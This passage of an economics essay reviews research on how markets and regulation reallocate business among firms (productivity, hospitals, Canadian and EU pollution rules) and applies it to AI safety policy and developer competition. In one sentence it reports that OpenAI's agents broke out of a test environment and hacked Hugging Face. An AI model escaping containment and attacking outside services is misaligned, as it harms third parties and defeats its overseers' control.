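Here $A_i$ is the firm's physical productivity, and $\tau_i$ is a burden specific to that firm, expressed as a tax on its revenue. The exponent $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when customers switch more readily between firms. Firms with a higher $S_i$ hire more people, and those below a certain level close. With $\rho$ at 0.8, a firm that is 20 percent more productive than its rival is still smaller if its burden exceeds about 14 percent of revenue and the rival has none. Labour rules that apply only to firms above a certain size have the same effect as a tax, as do regulations that officials enforce against only some firms.

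The three economists assume in their model that the United States has no such burdens. The model therefore shows how large the burdens elsewhere would have to be to explain the gap, but not that they do explain it.

### Firms survive on profit

Productivity is easy for markets to favour, because a more productive firm can undercut its rivals, but markets don't select for it directly. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) uses separate data on quantities and prices for American producers of simple goods such as bread, concrete and petrol. Most earlier research had only revenue data.

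The difference matters because revenue depends on both efficiency and price. Suppose two concrete plants use identical labour, materials and machines. One makes 110 loads and sells them at $90 each, while the other makes 100 and sells them at $100 each. The first plant is 10 percent more efficient, but its revenue is $9,900, compared with $10,000 for the second. A researcher who saw only revenue would rank the second plant slightly higher.

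In the data too, plants with high physical productivity tended to charge less, and plants with high revenue for their inputs tended to charge more. The two measures are still strongly correlated, at about 0.75. But studies that linked survival to the revenue measure had mixed together low costs and strong demand, and so understated how much each helps a plant survive. The economists measured demand by how much a plant sold beyond what its price would predict. They found that demand mattered more for survival than efficiency did, so an efficient plant with few loyal buyers may close while a wasteful one with many stays open.

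New plants also charged less than old ones, so decompositions based on revenue understate entrants' efficiency. Correcting for this slightly strengthens the case for replacement.

Safety is less closely tied to profit than efficiency is, because a precaution usually adds to a developer's costs while much of the benefit goes to outsiders, as with pollution control. A market that steadily moves business to the most profitable developers can therefore still have a $\beta$ for safety of zero or less.

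### Heart attack patients and better hospitals

Buyers can respond to quality that they can't easily judge for themselves, as American hospitals show. Health economists had long doubted that better hospitals would grow, because patients know little about which hospitals are good and insurance pays most of the bill. Chandra, Finkelstein and colleagues (2016), in *Health Care Exceptionalism?*, tested this on patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. They looked at heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, and hip and knee replacements.

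They measured quality by survival after 30 days, readmission within 30 days, how often hospitals gave the recommended treatments, and patients' satisfaction. They adjusted the survival and readmission rates for how ill each hospital's patients were. A hospital whose heart attack survival rate was 1 percentage point higher than at other hospitals in its area had about 17 percent more heart attack patients in 2008, and its patient numbers grew 1.5 percentage points faster over the next two years.

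Patient satisfaction was the exception. The survey asked about matters such as quiet rooms and how well nurses communicated, and hospitals that did well on it tended to have fewer emergency patients. A hospital one standard deviation above average on satisfaction had over a quarter fewer heart attack patients. Satisfaction was also slightly negatively correlated with survival. These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to rate AI developers by user satisfaction.

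People having a heart attack cannot compare hospital statistics. But only about half of those who arrived through the emergency department went to the nearest hospital, so a relative, a doctor or an ambulance driver must often have chosen another for them. The link between quality and patient numbers was stronger for patients transferred from another hospital, who had more time and usually a clinician to advise them. The closest equivalent for AI may be a company's security team, which can test a model before thousands of employees start to use it.

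Chandra and colleagues also used the formula of Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan to break down the rise in heart attack survival between 1996 and 2008, which was 3.9 percentage points.

| Part | Share of the gain in heart attack survival (%) |
|---|---|
| Hospitals improving | 77 |
| Patients moving to hospitals that were already better in 1996 | 0 |
| Cross term: hospitals that improved also gaining patients | 16 |
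| Entry | 5 |
| Exit | 2 |

They group the last four rows as reallocation and attribute about a quarter of the gain to it. The figure was 18 percent for heart failure and 6 percent for pneumonia. "Entry" and "exit" are loose terms here, because they include hospitals that simply rose above or fell below the study's minimum number of patients.

The zero in the second row is surprising. Patients went to hospitals that were getting better rather than to a fixed group of excellent ones, so the market rewarded improvement more than reputation. Alternatively, hospitals with more heart attack patients may have got better through practice, in which case growth came before improvement.

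A rough calculation suggests that the growth figures and the split are consistent. The standard deviation of heart attack survival rates across hospitals was about 3 percentage points. If the link between quality and growth had always been as strong as in 2008–10, the movement of patients to better hospitals would have added about 0.14 percentage points to survival every two years, or 0.8 over twelve years. The last four rows of the table add up to 0.9. The 0.8 estimate is probably a little high, since the link was weaker in the 1990s, before public websites made hospitals easier to compare.

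Business is more likely to move to better hospitals than to more cautious AI developers, for two reasons. First, the patient is the one who dies if the hospital is bad, so patients and their families have every reason to care about quality. Second, because insurance pays, hospitals lost no patients by using more resources to reach the same survival rate. An AI developer's customers bear the higher prices or delays that its caution causes, while much of the benefit may go to strangers.

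### Whether safety sells

Optimists think the interests of AI developers' business customers overlap a good deal with the public's. A company that gives an AI agent access to its files wants one that follows instructions, stays within its permissions and reports honestly on what it has done. Much of the research that makes models safer also makes them more predictable, and therefore more useful. The failings that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would have bothered paying customers too.

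Pessimists argue that computing costs so much that only very large investors and technology companies can supply what a leading developer needs, and these backers expect a return. A developer that might spend billions on a model and then decline to sell it for reasons beyond its own legal risk is a worse investment than one that would sell it. On this view, only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier, because other developers lose their funding or learn to behave the same way. The pessimists' favourite example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, the company's main backer, offered to hire him and the staff who wanted to follow, and within days he had his job back.

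They add that caution takes time, since tests delay a release and a failed test may mean retraining the model. A developer with a better model attracts more money and can use the model to help build the next one, so a small delay may grow into a large gap. If this is right, even good safety research could backfire, because as long as precautions are voluntary, careful developers will adopt them, slow down and lose the lead to careless ones.

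Many people inside the industry accept some version of this. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 asking the US government to back an international way to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They said no developer could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". The claim is convenient for their employers, since it excuses them from acting first. But the signatories see the pressure firsthand, and they were asking for limits on their own work.

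The pessimists' argument holds only if caution is expensive and customers are indifferent to it, and neither is always true. When a precaution also prevents failures that customers would notice, the developer may earn back the cost. The argument is much stronger for precautions against rare disasters, because customers notice the delay but not the accident that the precaution prevented.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

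In February 2026 a dispute over military AI tested both large and small customers. Anthropic had asked the US Department of Defense for assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and blacklisted the company. A few hours later, OpenAI secured a contract to put its own models on classified military networks (IBTimes UK, *ChatGPT Users Revolt*, 2026). OpenAI replaced Anthropic on a deal worth up to $200 million, according to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

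Consumers reacted within a day. On Saturday 28 February, nearly four times as many Americans removed the ChatGPT app as on the day before, according to Sensor Tower (2026). The typical daily change over the previous month had been 9 percent. Removals then averaged three times their earlier level up to 3 March. Tech Digest, using the same firm's data, reported that downloads of Claude rose by 37 percent on the Friday and 51 percent on the Saturday, while ChatGPT's fell by 13 percent on the Saturday and another 5 percent on the Sunday. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude was the most downloaded app across all types of phone in the US by Monday, and that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store had jumped by 775 percent on the Saturday.

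Users did switch developers on ethical grounds, and few industries have seen this happen so fast. But the shift was small compared with ChatGPT's user base, which was still 250.5 million people a day on mobile phones worldwide, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash*. ChatGPT's share of AI assistant users fell below half by the end of May, but rivals were improving their products throughout, and nobody has separated the boycott's effect from the effect of those improvements. Downloading an app is also a weak commitment, because people can keep two assistants on one phone, and many pay for neither. At $20 a month, Anthropic would need about 830,000 new subscribers for a full year to bring in $200 million.

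The users were responding to a simple story about weapons and surveillance, which anybody could follow without reading a test report. More technical caution had the opposite effect in September, when some users promised to leave OpenAI because it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. These may not have been the same customers, but a developer watching both episodes could reasonably conclude that it would gain users by refusing a military contract and lose them by withholding a product.

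The government did more than take its business elsewhere. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also restricts government contractors' use of the company's products. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm HSF Kramer said in November that the majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

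The designation closely resembles the firm-specific burden in Bartelsman and colleagues' model. It falls on one developer for a reason unrelated to the quality of its product, and it could make that developer smaller than its quality deserves. Supporters of the Pentagon would answer that a supplier who can limit how the armed forces use a system is a worse supplier for their purposes. That is a fair point about what one buyer wants, but it also shows the difficulty with relying on buyers. The government might use its purchasing to reward careful developers, but here it has used it against a developer that set limits.

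### Whether competition removes careful developers

Anthropic gave up a large contract on principle and hasn't fallen behind, though it should have if only profit-maximisers survive at the frontier. In September, seven months after the Pentagon turned against it, Karpf described it as the company winning the commercial competition. This is strong evidence against the view that any costly principle will ruin a developer.

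Refusing two military uses is weaker evidence against the argument about speed, because it gives up revenue but doesn't delay the next model, as a long pause in training would. OpenAI has come closer to testing whether a firm can pause and remain competitive. Altman said that the company paused its own model training after its agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI remained competitive, but the pause followed an embarrassing public incident, which gave customers and investors more reason than usual to tolerate it.

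Competition could make an industry worse without driving any firm out. The four developers that weakened or voided their pledges to pause are all still in business. In a decomposition, this change would appear as surviving firms getting worse, with no exit to draw attention to it. Moving business to careful developers could therefore fail to improve the industry if competing for that business makes them less careful. Suppose the careful developer in the market described earlier increases its share from 40 to 60 percent, but competing for those customers lowers its score from 70 to 60. The market's average score would fall from 58 to 56.

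A buyer can guard against this by making its business conditional on safety. A hospital network or a bank could write safety requirements into the contract, pay for outside tests each year and keep a second supplier ready. The developer would then lose the business if its standards slipped, much as hospitals gained patients when they improved. Few individual users could do the same, and even a large buyer has reason to test mainly for failures that would hurt it.

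## What pollution studies found, and how regulation worked

Although customers have little reason to switch to a cleaner factory, manufacturing has become much cleaner. In the United States, its emissions of most air pollutants fell by 52 to 69 percent from 1990 to 2008, while the real value of the goods it shipped rose by 35 percent. Najjar and Cherniwchan (2017), in *Environmental Regulations and the Clean-Up of Manufacturing*, cite these figures from the economist Arik Levinson. Researchers have since tried to find out how much of the improvement came from factories changing their methods, how much came from dirty factories losing business or closing, and how much regulation contributed to each.

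### Scale, composition and technique

A country's factories can emit less for three reasons. They may produce less overall, which economists call the scale effect. Production may shift from dirty industries to clean ones, which is the composition effect. Or individual industries may emit less for each unit they produce, which is the technique effect.

If $X$ is total output, $\kappa_s$ is the share of industry $s$ in it and $e_s$ is that industry's emissions intensity, total pollution is

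$$Z = X\sum_s \kappa_s e_s$$

and a small change in it splits into

$$\frac{dZ}{Z} = \frac{dX}{X} + \sum_s \theta_s\frac{d\kappa_s}{\kappa_s} + \sum_s \theta_s\frac{de_s}{e_s}$$

where $\theta_s$ is the industry's share of all pollution. The three terms are scale, composition and technique. Over longer periods an interaction also appears, much like the cross term in Foster and colleagues' formula.

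Suppose a country makes steel and furniture of equal total value. Steel emits 9 kilograms of soot per $1,000 of output and furniture emits 1, so the average is 5. If steel shrinks to 30 percent of output, the average falls to 3.4 even though no factory is cleaner. If steel instead stays at half of output but cuts its emissions to 5 kilograms per $1,000, the average falls to 3, and the gain counts as technique because steel production became cleaner.

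Technique is by far the largest of the three. Shapiro and Walker (2015), in *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?*, assigned each of 1,440 American products its 1990 emissions intensity. They calculated how much factories would have polluted in later years if no product had become cleaner to make. The gap between that figure and actual emissions accounts for almost all of the improvement up to 2008. Earlier researchers had grouped products into broad industries, so a steelmaker that switched to a less polluting kind of steel would have seemed to improve its methods. Shapiro and Walker's finer categories remove most of that problem.

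Najjar and Cherniwchan found the same pattern in Canada, where manufacturing output rose by about 39 percent between 1992 and 2015.

| Pollutant | Change in emissions (%) | Change in emissions intensity (%) | Technique's share of the fall in intensity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles | −70 | −79 | 99 |
| Nitrogen oxides | −41 | −58 | 90 |
| Volatile organic compounds | −60 | −71 | 94 |
| Carbon monoxide | −63 | −74 | 99 |

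These figures are weaker evidence for reform than they appear, because the word "technique" is misleading. An industry's emissions intensity falls when plants become cleaner, but also when its dirtiest plant closes or loses customers to a cleaner one. The technique effect therefore includes all the sources of change that productivity researchers try to separate.

### Inside the technique effect

An industry's emissions intensity is the share-weighted average of its plants' intensities, so the productivity formulas work here too, except that lower is better. *Decomposing Changes in Establishment Level Emissions with Entry and Exit* (Holladay and LaPlue, 2020) uses American plant records to divide the technique effect into entry, exit, reallocation and within-plant change. For volatile organic compounds, which include many solvent fumes, nearly two-thirds of the fall in intensity came from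 plants getting cleaner. The other third came from business moving to cleaner plants, so entry and exit contributed almost nothing. The results for particles and sulphur dioxide were broadly similar, but reallocation mattered more for water pollution.

So most of the improvement in these industries came from reform, but about a third of what looked like better methods was a change in which plants made the goods.

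Location can have a similar effect. Andrew, Cherniwchan and colleagues (2025), in *Geography and the Technique Effect*, studied greenhouse gases across the whole Canadian economy from 2009 to 2022, when the technique effect lowered emissions intensity by 24 percent. Production moved over that period towards provinces where the same industry polluted more. If each industry in each province had kept its 2009 intensity, these moves would have raised Canada's emissions intensity by 14 percent. Intensity still fell because industries became cleaner within provinces, especially in those that were gaining business.

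Andrew and colleagues also warn that they know of no dataset with emissions and output for every firm in an economy, so plant-level studies rely on partial samples. This probably distorts the entry and exit figures most, because plants often have to report their emissions only above some minimum, so a plant that falls below it may disappear from the records without closing.

### Output measured in money

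Most researchers measure a plant's output by its sales, adjusted for the industry's average price. If one firm raises its prices faster than the rest, it will seem to produce more than it does. Suppose a cement works emits 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide while selling $5 million of cement. It then raises its price by 20 percent, sells the same quantity and emits the same amount. If the industry's average price hasn't changed, the plant's measured emissions intensity falls by 17 percent.

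In *The Curious Case of the Missing Chinese Emissions*, Rodrigue, Sheng and Tan (2020) argue that such errors made Chinese manufacturers look much cleaner than they were. Between 2000 and 2005, the sector's output, measured the usual way, rose by nearly 150 percent, while its sulphur dioxide emissions rose by just over 75 percent. Chinese firms appeared to have become far cleaner while officials rarely enforced the pollution rules.

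Rodrigue and colleagues estimated each firm's markup, the gap between its price and the cost of producing one more unit, and removed its effect. After this correction, emissions rose almost in line with output. Better technology held back emissions growth by 14 percent, but dirtier firms grew faster than clean ones and cancelled the gain. More than 90 percent of this shift took place between existing firms. The standard method had therefore overstated how much firms had reformed and understated how much the shift toward dirtier firms was making the industry dirtier.

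This is the same problem that Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson found in productivity research, where measures based on revenue reflect prices as well as efficiency. It would matter for AI if someone measured safety incidents per dollar of revenue. A developer that doubled its prices and kept its customers would halve its incident rate, even if it had as many incidents as before.

### How much regulation explains

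To find out why pollution fell, Shapiro and Walker built a model in which firms spend money on cleaning up to avoid a tax on pollution. American firms actually face hundreds of overlapping rules instead of one tax, so the economists calculated how high a single tax would have had to be for firms to choose the output and emissions on record. This implied tax more than doubled between 1990 and 2008. In the model, stricter regulation accounted for most of the fall in emissions, and changes in productivity had only small effects.

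Because Shapiro and Walker infer the tax from what firms did, anything else that made firms cleaner may look like stricter regulation. Rodrigue and colleagues make this objection to the whole approach. If a model assumes that markups and technology don't change, it can only attribute a fall in a firm's emissions intensity to regulation.

Shapiro and Walker give a partial answer by doing the same calculation for carbon dioxide, which American law hardly restricted in those years. The implied tax barely moved. If rising markups had produced the apparent clean-up, carbon dioxide per dollar of sales should have fallen too. The contrast makes it hard to believe that regulation played only a minor part.

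Germany shows what can happen when the pressure to cut emissions weakens. *Is Germany Becoming the European Pollution Haven?* (von Graevenitz, Rottner and Richter, 2023) applied Shapiro and Walker's model to carbon emissions. It found that the implied price of emitting carbon, which here includes the cost of energy, fell in most industries between 2005 and 2019, and fell further in Germany than in the rest of the EU. German manufacturers' carbon emissions rose by about 32 million tonnes between 2003 and 2017, while their emissions per euro of output fell only slightly. Firms evidently don't get steadily cleaner just because technology improves over time.

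### Canada's air quality standards

Canada provides better evidence on how regulation works, because one policy covered two pollutants that cost very different amounts to clean up. In 2000 the federal and provincial governments set limits on fine particles and ozone in the air of every sizeable town. Factories emit fine particles directly, whereas ozone forms partly from the nitrogen oxides they release when burning fuel.

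If a town's air breached a limit, its province set stricter conditions in the annual operating permits of plants in certain industries, including steel, pulp and paper, lumber, metal smelting and concrete. In most cases a plant could comply either by adopting cleaner equipment from a federal list of good practices or by doing less of whatever caused the pollution.

Najjar and Cherniwchan had confidential records of individual plants' emissions and sales from 2004 to 2010. If a steel mill's emissions fell after its town breached a limit, the cause might have been a local recession or a fall in the price of steel rather than regulation. They used a triple-difference design, which removes the effects of both local and industry-wide changes like these.

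Suppose a town breaches the ozone limit, and its steel mills then cut their emissions by 30 percent. Its bakeries, which the rules don't target, cut theirs by 10 percent, perhaps because of a local slump. The mills' cut is 20 points larger than the bakeries'. But in a town that never breached the limit, the mills' cut is also 5 points larger, perhaps because of a bad year for steel. Subtracting 5 from 20 gives an estimated effect of the regulation of 15 points.

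With many plants, years and towns, the two economists did this by regression:

$$\ln y_{pict} = \beta_{PM}T^{PM}_{ict} + \beta_{O3}T^{O3}_{ict} + \rho_p + \xi_{ct} + \lambda_{it} + \varepsilon_{pict}$$

Here $y_{pict}$ is the emissions, sales or emissions intensity of plant $p$, in industry $i$ and town $c$, in year $t$. The variable $T^{PM}$ is 1 if the plant belongs to a targeted industry and its town is over the limit for fine particles that year, and 0 otherwise. $T^{O3}$ is defined the same way for ozone. The terms $\rho_p$, $\xi_{ct}$ and $\lambda_{it}$ account for fixed differences between plants, for anything that affects a whole town in a given year, and for anything that affects a whole industry in a given year. The error term is $\varepsilon$. The coefficients $\beta_{PM}$ and $\beta_{O3}$ measure the effects of the two standards.

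The design is convincing because plants had little control over whether they faced the stricter rules. The limits were national, and wind carries both pollutants long distances, with some of the pollution coming from the United States. The design has two weaknesses, which bias the results in opposite directions. If a regulated steel mill loses orders to a mill in a cleaner town, the second mill's growth makes the first one's decline look larger than it was. A plant that makes a permanent improvement stays clean after its town meets the limit again, which makes the regulation look less effective than it was.

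### Why fixed costs matter

Nitrogen oxides are fairly cheap to reduce, because a plant can burn its fuel more efficiently or fit a better burner. Reducing fine particles usually requires a large filtration system, which is expensive however much the plant produces. The American government has estimated that removing a ton of nitrogen oxides with a low-emission burner costs $200 to $1,000, while removing a ton of fine particles costs $1,000 to $20,000 with one kind of filter and $2,000 to $100,000 with another.

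Najjar and Cherniwchan adapted a model by Marc Melitz, one of the two economists behind the Melitz-Polanec formula, to show how this difference affects a plant's response. Its logic fits in a few lines. Let $V$ be what a plant earns each year before overheads. Stricter rules reduce this by a fraction $d$ if the plant keeps its old equipment. Cleaner equipment avoids that loss but adds a fixed cost of $F$ a year. Cleaning up is therefore worthwhile if

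$$dV > F$$

and the plant stays open if the better of the two options still covers its overheads. Suppose that $d$ is 20 percent and overheads are $400,000 a year. The table shows what plants of different sizes do when the equipment is expensive and when it is cheap.

| Yearly earnings before overheads | Equipment costs $1 million a year | Equipment costs $50,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 to $450,000 | Closes | Closes |
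| $450,000 to $500,000 | Closes | Cleans up |
| $500,000 to $5 million | Keeps old equipment and produces less | Cleans up |
| Over $5 million | Cleans up | Cleans up |

Almost every plant reforms if equipment is cheap, but if it is expensive, only the largest do, while the smallest close and the rest shrink. The industry gets cleaner either way, though in the second case mainly through reallocation and exit. In the full model, prices can also rise as plants close, and some very productive plants already have the best equipment, so they don't need to change.

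### What the Canadian plants did

The estimates mostly match these predictions. The first three rows of the table are in log points, and the last row gives the change in the number of plants.

| Effect of the relevant standard | Plants emitting fine particles | Plants emitting nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | −15.1 | −32.5 |
| Emissions per dollar of sales | −4.3 (could be zero) | −28.6 |
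| Sales | −10.8 | −3.9 (could be zero) |
| Number of plants in an industry and town | −1.1 | −0.5 (could be zero) |

In each column, the first figure is the sum of the next two. Plants that emitted nitrogen oxides made almost 90 percent of their reduction by getting cleaner. Plants that emitted fine particles made over 70 percent of theirs by selling less, and some closed. Najjar and Cherniwchan describe the fall in intensity of 28.6 log points as 29 percent, though it converts to about 25 percent.

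The estimates are less precise than this contrast suggests. For fine particles, the data can't rule out a fall in intensity of about a fifth. The nitrogen oxide results barely pass a loose test of statistical significance, and the estimate for those plants' sales is so imprecise that a large fall is possible. Some plants counted as closed may have stayed open but no longer emitted enough to have to report.

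The two economists also did not observe what each plant would have had to pay. The nitrogen oxide plants were larger, with average sales of C$342 million, compared with C$195 million for the fine-particle plants, so they may have found any improvement easier to afford. A further test makes the fixed-cost explanation more plausible. Among the fine-particle plants, the more productive ones mainly reduced their emissions intensity, while the least productive mainly cut output. Among the nitrogen oxide plants, those with high and low productivity both became cleaner. Fixed costs would produce this pattern, which is harder to explain by plant size alone.

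*Do Environmental Regulations Affect the Decision to Export?* (Cherniwchan and Najjar, 2020), a related study of plants emitting fine particles, also suggests that the standards burdened small producers most. In its preliminary results, the standards reduced exports by 20 percent at the average plant that kept exporting and by 35 percent at the smallest ones.

Najjar and Cherniwchan combined their estimates with a decomposition to work out how much the standards contributed to the national clean-up. The table shows how much of the total fall in manufacturing's emissions intensity between 2004 and 2010 each route explains.

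| Route | Fine particles (%) | Nitrogen oxides (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Within-plant change | 3.4 | 40.9 |
| Reallocation | 10.9 | 14.0 |
| Exit | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| Interaction | −0.4 | −2.5 |
| Total explained by the standards | 21.2 | 61.0 |

Adding the reallocation and exit figures together is safer than reading them separately. The exit term has a reference level of zero, like the original formula of Baily and colleagues. Because low scores are good here, it counts every closure as an improvement, even if the plant was cleaner than its rivals. The reallocation term has an opposite error, so the two cancel in the sum. The sum is 18 of the 21 points for fine particles and about 22 of the 61 for nitrogen oxides, though the nitrogen oxides figure depends on estimates for sales and closures that could be zero.

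The published version, *Environmental Regulations and the Cleanup of Manufacturing* (Najjar and Cherniwchan 2021), puts the standards' contribution at just under 40 percent. It concentrates on fine particles, for which the earlier estimate was 21 percent, so the estimate has nearly doubled. Reallocation is still the main route. In a blog post on the later version, Najjar (2020) wrote that reallocation alone explained about a quarter of the technique effect, and that the within-plant part was small because cleaner processes usually have high fixed costs. The later version therefore still supports the finding that expensive improvements come through reallocation, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The contrast with nitrogen oxides rests mainly on the working paper.

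According to the working paper, when a town's air improved, its plants faced looser conditions again, and some went back to dirtier methods. In one case a plant got permission to replace a low-emission gas burner with a cheaper type that polluted more. Such reversals should worry reformers. An improvement that costs little to make may also cost little to undo, whereas a plant that has already paid for a large filter has less to gain by removing it.

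### Plant closures under European carbon trading

The EU's carbon market is a test of whether a price on pollution works differently from permit conditions. Industrial plants must hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. They get some allowances free, and can buy more or sell any they don't need. In 2013 the EU began basing free allowances on the emissions of the cleanest plants making the same product, so dirty plants lost the most free allowances.

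In *Carbon Permits, Plant Emissions and Industry Dynamics*, Marchioro compared French plants that lost many free permits with plants in the same activity that lost fewer. The first group cut emissions more, and began doing so before the loss took effect. But at least a third of the reduction came from plants closing or from companies moving production between their own plants. A study that followed only plants still operating at the end would have missed the closures.

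Plants under tighter permit limits were at least 50 percent more likely to leave the carbon market. Plants whose owner had no other plant were up to 120 percent more likely to leave than plants in larger groups, which could move work to a cleaner plant. Marchioro separated plants that only left the market from those that stopped production altogether, which avoids the doubt about closures in the Canadian data. Both kinds tended to be the plants furthest behind the cleanest producers, so closures removed the plants the policy was meant to pressure.

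In a perfect market, the number of free permits shouldn't affect how cleanly a plant operates. A plant that uses a permit gives up the chance to sell it, so each tonne emitted costs the market price whether the permit was free or not. Losing free permits is more like getting a yearly bill, which a plant with thin profits may be unable to pay. The French closures therefore fit the same explanation as the Canadian ones, although carbon differs from fine particles in other ways. Von Graevenitz and colleagues point out that no affordable filter for carbon dioxide exists, so firms have to save energy or change fuel. It is unclear how large the fixed costs of those changes are.

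### Where the harm goes

A firm can lower its own emissions by passing the work, or the waste, to someone else. Holladay and LaPlue found that as American plants released less pollution directly into water, they sent more waste to public treatment works. This may still reduce pollution overall, since a treatment works can remove much of it. But the plant's records show the whole reduction, even if some of the pollution gets through treatment and appears in someone else's records.

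Imports may have had a similar effect in Canada. Fosu and Yu (2026), in *The Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, compared firms in towns that came under the air quality standards with firms elsewhere. Firms in the regulated towns increased their imports by about 50 percent relative to the inputs they used. If foreign suppliers took over the dirtiest stages of production, some of the pollution moved abroad too.

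That evidence is still weak. It comes from a set of slides, and Fosu and Yu measured imports rather than foreign pollution. Most of the new imports came from high-income countries, many of which also have strict rules. Wholesalers and retailers in the same towns also imported more. Fosu and Yu think the standards had disrupted local supply chains, but something else about those towns could have raised imports generally. The slides do show that a national total can exaggerate what a policy achieved, particularly when plants comply by producing less, because other producers will make the goods if customers still want them.

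### Which AI safety measures have high fixed costs

The Canadian results raise the question of how the cost of a safety measure changes with a developer's size. AI developers rarely publish what their safety measures cost, so the answer has to be inferred from the kind of work each measure involves.

Some precautions cost roughly the same however many customers a developer has. Protecting a model from theft by a foreign intelligence service requires secure buildings, vetted staff and constant monitoring. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires specialists and a safe place for them to work. Research into new ways of controlling models is also a largely fixed cost. If such a programme costs $50 million a year, it takes 0.5% of revenue at a developer that earns $10 billion a year and 50% at one that earns $100 million.

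Other costs grow with use. A developer that runs a second model to check every conversation pays more as its customers ask more questions. If the checks add 2 percent to its computing bill, they add about 2 percent for a small rival too, so they won't necessarily drive the rival out of business.

A third group of measures costs little for almost any developer. It includes reporting serious incidents, refusing certain customers, setting a minimum age and running tests that others have already published. Requiring these measures should work mainly through reform, as the nitrogen oxide rules did. Requiring strong protection against theft would probably lead the largest developers to comply and some smaller ones to sell their businesses or stop training advanced models. California's SB 53 applies its main duties to large developers, which spares small ones the fixed costs but also leaves their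 practices unchanged. A rule that was stricter for new developers than for existing ones would also change the result.

Pledges to pause don't fit any of these groups. They cost almost nothing to write, but if a model reaches the danger level, the developer loses whatever it would have earned during the delay. That loss is usually greatest for the most successful developer, whereas in Canada the strongest plants found it easiest to clean up. This may help explain why several developers weakened their promises to stop, which could cost them billions of dollars at the worst moment, while publishing fuller safety frameworks, which add a modest cost each year.

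The comparison with pollution is least reliable where a developer complies by serving fewer customers. A steel mill that halves its output roughly halves its emissions, so moving production from dirty mills to cleaner ones cuts pollution even if no mill improves. A developer that loses half its customers doesn't halve the chance that someone steals its most dangerous model, because a thief needs only one copy. For such risks, a rule like Canada's would have to offer developers a different choice, between paying for protection and training a less capable model. Serving fewer customers would work better against everyday harms, such as bad medical advice, which depend on how many people use the product.

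Policy can also change how much reform costs each company. Every Canadian plant needed its own filter, but developers can share a good set of safety tests at little extra cost. If a government laboratory tested everyone's models for dangerous abilities, a single public expense would replace a large fixed cost for each company, and small developers could then reform instead of leaving the industry. This wouldn't work as well for security, since each developer has to guard its own computers.

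Displacement is a risk with AI too. Suppose one developer starts blocking 1,000 harmful requests a day, and a rival's model answers 600 of them instead. The first developer's records would show 1,000 fewer harmful answers a day, although the total across both developers fell by only 400. A regulator who relied on those records would overestimate the reform's effect by a factor of 2.5.

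## Whether past shares predict what a policy will do

In many of the industries described so far, the largest part of the improvement came from firms that survived. For example, hospitals that got better account for 77 percent of the rise in American heart attack survival. Such figures may not predict what a policy will do. If 70 percent of an industry's past progress came from surviving firms, pressing firms to reform would not necessarily deliver 70 percent of the progress still available.

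The share of past improvement that came from surviving firms need not predict what a policy will do, because the share covers everything that happened, while a policy adds to what would happen anyway. Suppose a town's average hygiene score rises from 60 to 70, and seven of the ten points come from surviving restaurants that bought dishwashers. Once they all have dishwashers, inspecting them again might add one point, while closing the one filthy kitchen that remains might add four. The 70 percent figure would be correct, but inspectors who relied on it would choose the less effective policy.

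The share can also change completely depending on the kind of improvement. Over the same years, Canada's air quality standards reduced one pollutant mainly through cleaner plants and another mainly through lower output.

### When the reallocation term is wrong

Petrin and Levinsohn raise the more basic objection that the standard reallocation term needn't measure an economic gain. An economy benefits when workers move to where one more worker adds the most value. That isn't always the most efficient firm, which may already have so many workers that another would add little.

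Suppose two bakeries share 125 workers. With $l$ workers, the first makes $20\sqrt{l}$ loaves an hour and the second makes $10\sqrt{l}$, so the first is twice as efficient. If the first has 100 workers and the second has 25, they make 200 and 50 loaves, or 250 in total. One more worker would add about one loaf at either bakery, so moving workers between them can't raise the total. If 21 workers move to the first bakery, the two make 220 and 20 loaves, and the total falls to 240. But the average of their efficiencies, 20 and 10, weighted by their workers, rises from 18 to 19.68, and the usual formulas count this as a gain from reallocation.

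Petrin and Levinsohn's alternative method values each movement of labour or materials by what it adds to output, minus what it costs. They compared it with the standard method using data on Chilean manufacturing from 1980 to 1995. By their measure, reallocation raised productivity in almost every year and accounted for about half of productivity growth. The standard reallocation term was negative in about half the years and often many times larger in magnitude than theirs.

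Reallocation can also look like reform. Nishida, Petrin and Polanec (2013), in *Exploring Reallocation's Apparent Weak Contribution to Growth*, give an example of two plants where a barrier keeps too many workers at the second. When the barrier goes, workers move to the first plant and output per worker rises by 0.054 units, or nearly 3 percent. Neither plant's technology has changed, so the whole gain comes from the move. But the standard split gives +0.262 for plants improving, −0.028 for reallocation and −0.179 for the cross term. A researcher would conclude that the plants had improved by almost five times the total gain and that moving workers had done harm, because the second plant produces more per worker once it has fewer of them, which looks like better management.

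The problem seems to be common in real data. Nishida and colleagues used records from Chile, Colombia and Slovenia covering 40 country-years. When they valued inputs by what an extra unit would produce, reallocation added to growth in 36 of the 40 and accounted for most of the growth. This problem may partly explain why earlier studies found such high within-plant shares of labour productivity growth, from 79 to 120 percent.

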